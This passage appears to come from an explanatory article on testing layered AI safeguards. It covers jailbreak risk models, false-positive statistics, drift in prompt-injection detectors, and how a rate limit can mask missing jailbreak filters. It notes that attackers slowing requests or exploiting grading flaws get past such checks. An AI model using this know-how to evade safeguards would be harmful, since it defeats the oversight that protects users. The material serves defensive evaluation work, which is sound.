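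The developer then uses the curves to estimate risk. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can use ten a day, so an unguarded model would supply them in 10 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 50 days as after 10 with an unguarded model. The developer combines this with an estimate of how many people would persist that long. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but it shows why the time needed to evade safeguards matters. A safeguard that adds 40 days stops anyone who would have given up after 20, even if a determined attacker can eventually get past it.

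### How precisely a test can measure false positives

Harmless conversations are far easier to collect than successful attacks, but measuring a low false positive rate still takes a large sample. If a stack flags 10 of 10,000 harmless conversations, the measured rate is 0.1%, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. On a service with ten million harmless conversations a day, that range means between 4,800 and 18,400 wrong refusals daily. Measuring a 0.1% rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 380,000 conversations, enough to produce about 380 flags.

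If all ten flagged conversations came from one biologist, they would be weak evidence about the overall rate because they would not be independent. Sampling one conversation per user reduces this problem.

### Why thresholds drift

A threshold keeps its false positive rate only on text similar to the text used to set it. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the threshold to flag the top 0.1%. If harmless inputs on another service score half a standard deviation higher, perhaps because more of them concern medicine, the same threshold flags 0.48% of them. If they score half a standard deviation lower, it flags 0.017% and probably misses more attacks.

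Anthropic's original pair of classifiers and its exchange classifier had the same target refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, but on production traffic the rate was 0.073% for the pair and about half that, 0.038%, for the exchange classifier.

Akinrele and Gowda examined the problem in May 2026 with detectors for prompt injection. They trained the detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets, and used another 149 to choose the threshold with the best macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts. They then kept each threshold fixed while testing on 149 more prompts from the same datasets and on three collections from elsewhere. They repeated the process with three different divisions of the training data. The average results for one detector, fine-tuned from a small language model called RoBERTa, were:

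| Test prompts | Macro-F1 at the fixed threshold | Chance that an attack outscores a harmless prompt | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets | 0.954 | 98% | 55% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.748 | 87% | 44% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 0.636 | 83% | 11% |
| Standard injection benchmark | 0.643 | 84% | 10% |

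The detector also became worse at ranking attacks above harmless prompts, so thresholds can't explain the whole decline. A comparison on the standard benchmark helps to separate ranking from threshold placement. RoBERTa ranked prompts better than a simpler detector (84% against 80%) but had a lower macro-F1 at its fixed threshold (0.643 against 0.730), probably because that threshold was in the wrong place for the new prompts.

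The last column is optimistic because Akinrele and Gowda chose a new threshold for each collection, which an operator can do only with labelled examples of the new traffic. They don't report false positive rates at the fixed thresholds, so their results don't show how far those rates drifted. Their data would also have been too small to set a 1% rate. Only 41 of the prompts used to choose thresholds were harmless, and even if none of them were false positives, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%.

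Commercial-style tools have the same weakness. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner in the same study, caught 33% of attacks on the standard benchmark at a 5% false positive rate, but only 0.3% when the harmless prompts had suspicious wording.

Each layer of a stack can drift by a different amount, so operators need to recheck the whole stack's refusal rate on their own recent traffic. They also need to check how often each layer flags, because the total can stay stable if one layer flags more while another flags less.

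### How one control can hide another's failure

A stack can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) built four mock chatbot services and ran an automated scanner against each. The first had no defences, the second had only a filter that refused certain phrases, and the third had only budget controls, including a limit of five requests per second from one address. The fourth had both, plus a login for its tools and a filter for leaked credentials. The scanner recorded 40 signs of successful attack on the first service, 25 on the second, 6 on the third and none on the fourth.

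The third service had nothing to stop jailbreaks, leaks of its hidden instructions or disclosure of credentials. The scanner found none of these problems because it sent requests so quickly that the rate limit rejected them. If the operator had later relaxed the limit for paying customers, that would have exposed all three weaknesses without any change to the safety filters.

In a second test, Maiorano sent 60 attack prompts and 300 rewordings of them. At full speed, the third and fourth services blocked 98% to 100%. When the requests came slowly enough to stay under the rate limit, as a real attacker could easily arrange, the third service blocked none. The fourth blocked 10% of the original prompts and 2% of the rewordings, the same rates as the phrase filter alone.

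The services were simple programs that mostly echoed their input, so the percentages don't carry over to a real product. The test also sent only chat messages, so it never used the fourth service's tool login. Maiorano then put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the same defences and found no additional blocks. But the test counted a block only when the service returned an error code or the filter's stock refusal, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini phrased differently.

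Any stack that stops at the first block can hide failures in its later layers. Suppose the first layer blocks 990 of 1,000 test attacks. The second layer then receives only ten, and if it misses five of them, its miss rate on such inputs could be anything from 19% to 81%. The operator would learn little about the second layer until the first one failed. Running every layer on every test input solves this, though the test then takes somewhat more computing.

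Testing layers one by one can miss faults in the connections between them. During development, Anthropic found that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks even with good classifiers, and it recommends testing the system end to end.

### What a convincing test records

The problems above, together with those in earlier experiments, suggest five things to record:

| Record | What the operator can learn from it |
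|---|---|
| Every layer's verdict on every input, including inputs that another layer has already blocked | Which misses overlap, and whether one layer is hiding another's faults |
| Results for the same attacks with no defence | How many attacks the model would have refused anyway |
| The refusal rate on ordinary traffic, held equal for all the stacks compared | Whether a stack catches more attacks only because it refuses more |
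| The model version and settings behind each verdict | Whether the results describe the system in use |
| An adaptive attack on the whole stack, with the hours spent by everyone who tried | What a person can find by searching for shared weaknesses |

A test should record requests for human review and blocks as separate verdicts, because Yang's conclusions changed depending on how the review requests were counted. It still needs fixed inputs alongside the adaptive attack, to compare layers and calculate φ.

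The grading needs testing too. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successful attackers mostly exploited weaknesses in how answers were scored, not in the safeguards. Anthropic also paid attackers as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to seek more detailed answers. A test with a different threshold might have found more serious attacks.

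### Official guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are meant to stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The evidence can include attacks by human testers, fixed datasets and automated attacks, and the institute wants outsiders to gather or review it. The institute accepts attacks on the combined safeguards or on individual ones. For a stack, the combined test matters more, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's results showed.

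Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, test most safeguards together but treat account bans separately. If testers kept losing their accounts, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, much as the rate limit cut Maiorano's scanner short. So in the main test, testers are only told when they would have been banned, and each such ban adds time to their score. A second group of testers measures how long it takes to get a new account. The main test still includes the input classifier, the output classifier and the model's own refusals together, so it captures their joint failures.

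The proposal also calls for a test at least as hard as real attacks. Testers need more skill than the expected attackers, the same access to information and tools, and pay that depends on success. They should hold no shares in the developer, because shares might give them a reason to let a product pass. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping testers separate from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce shared blind spots.

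This guidance agrees with the checklist on adaptive testing but has a different purpose. A developer who only wants to limit the risk from attacks can measure how long it takes to defeat the whole stack and ignore which layer failed. The developer needs each layer's verdicts when deciding what to repair, remove or add. The risk model of Clymer and colleagues also has no term for refused harmless requests, so a stack that refused everything would score perfectly unless the refusal rate were fixed separately.

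Clymer and colleagues' safety case continues after release, since many more people can then search for weaknesses. Testers keep attacking the system and watch for jailbreaks that others publish or sell, and the developer promises to fix a dangerous weakness, or restrict access, within a month. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for harms that need only a few answers from the model, a problem they leave unsolved.
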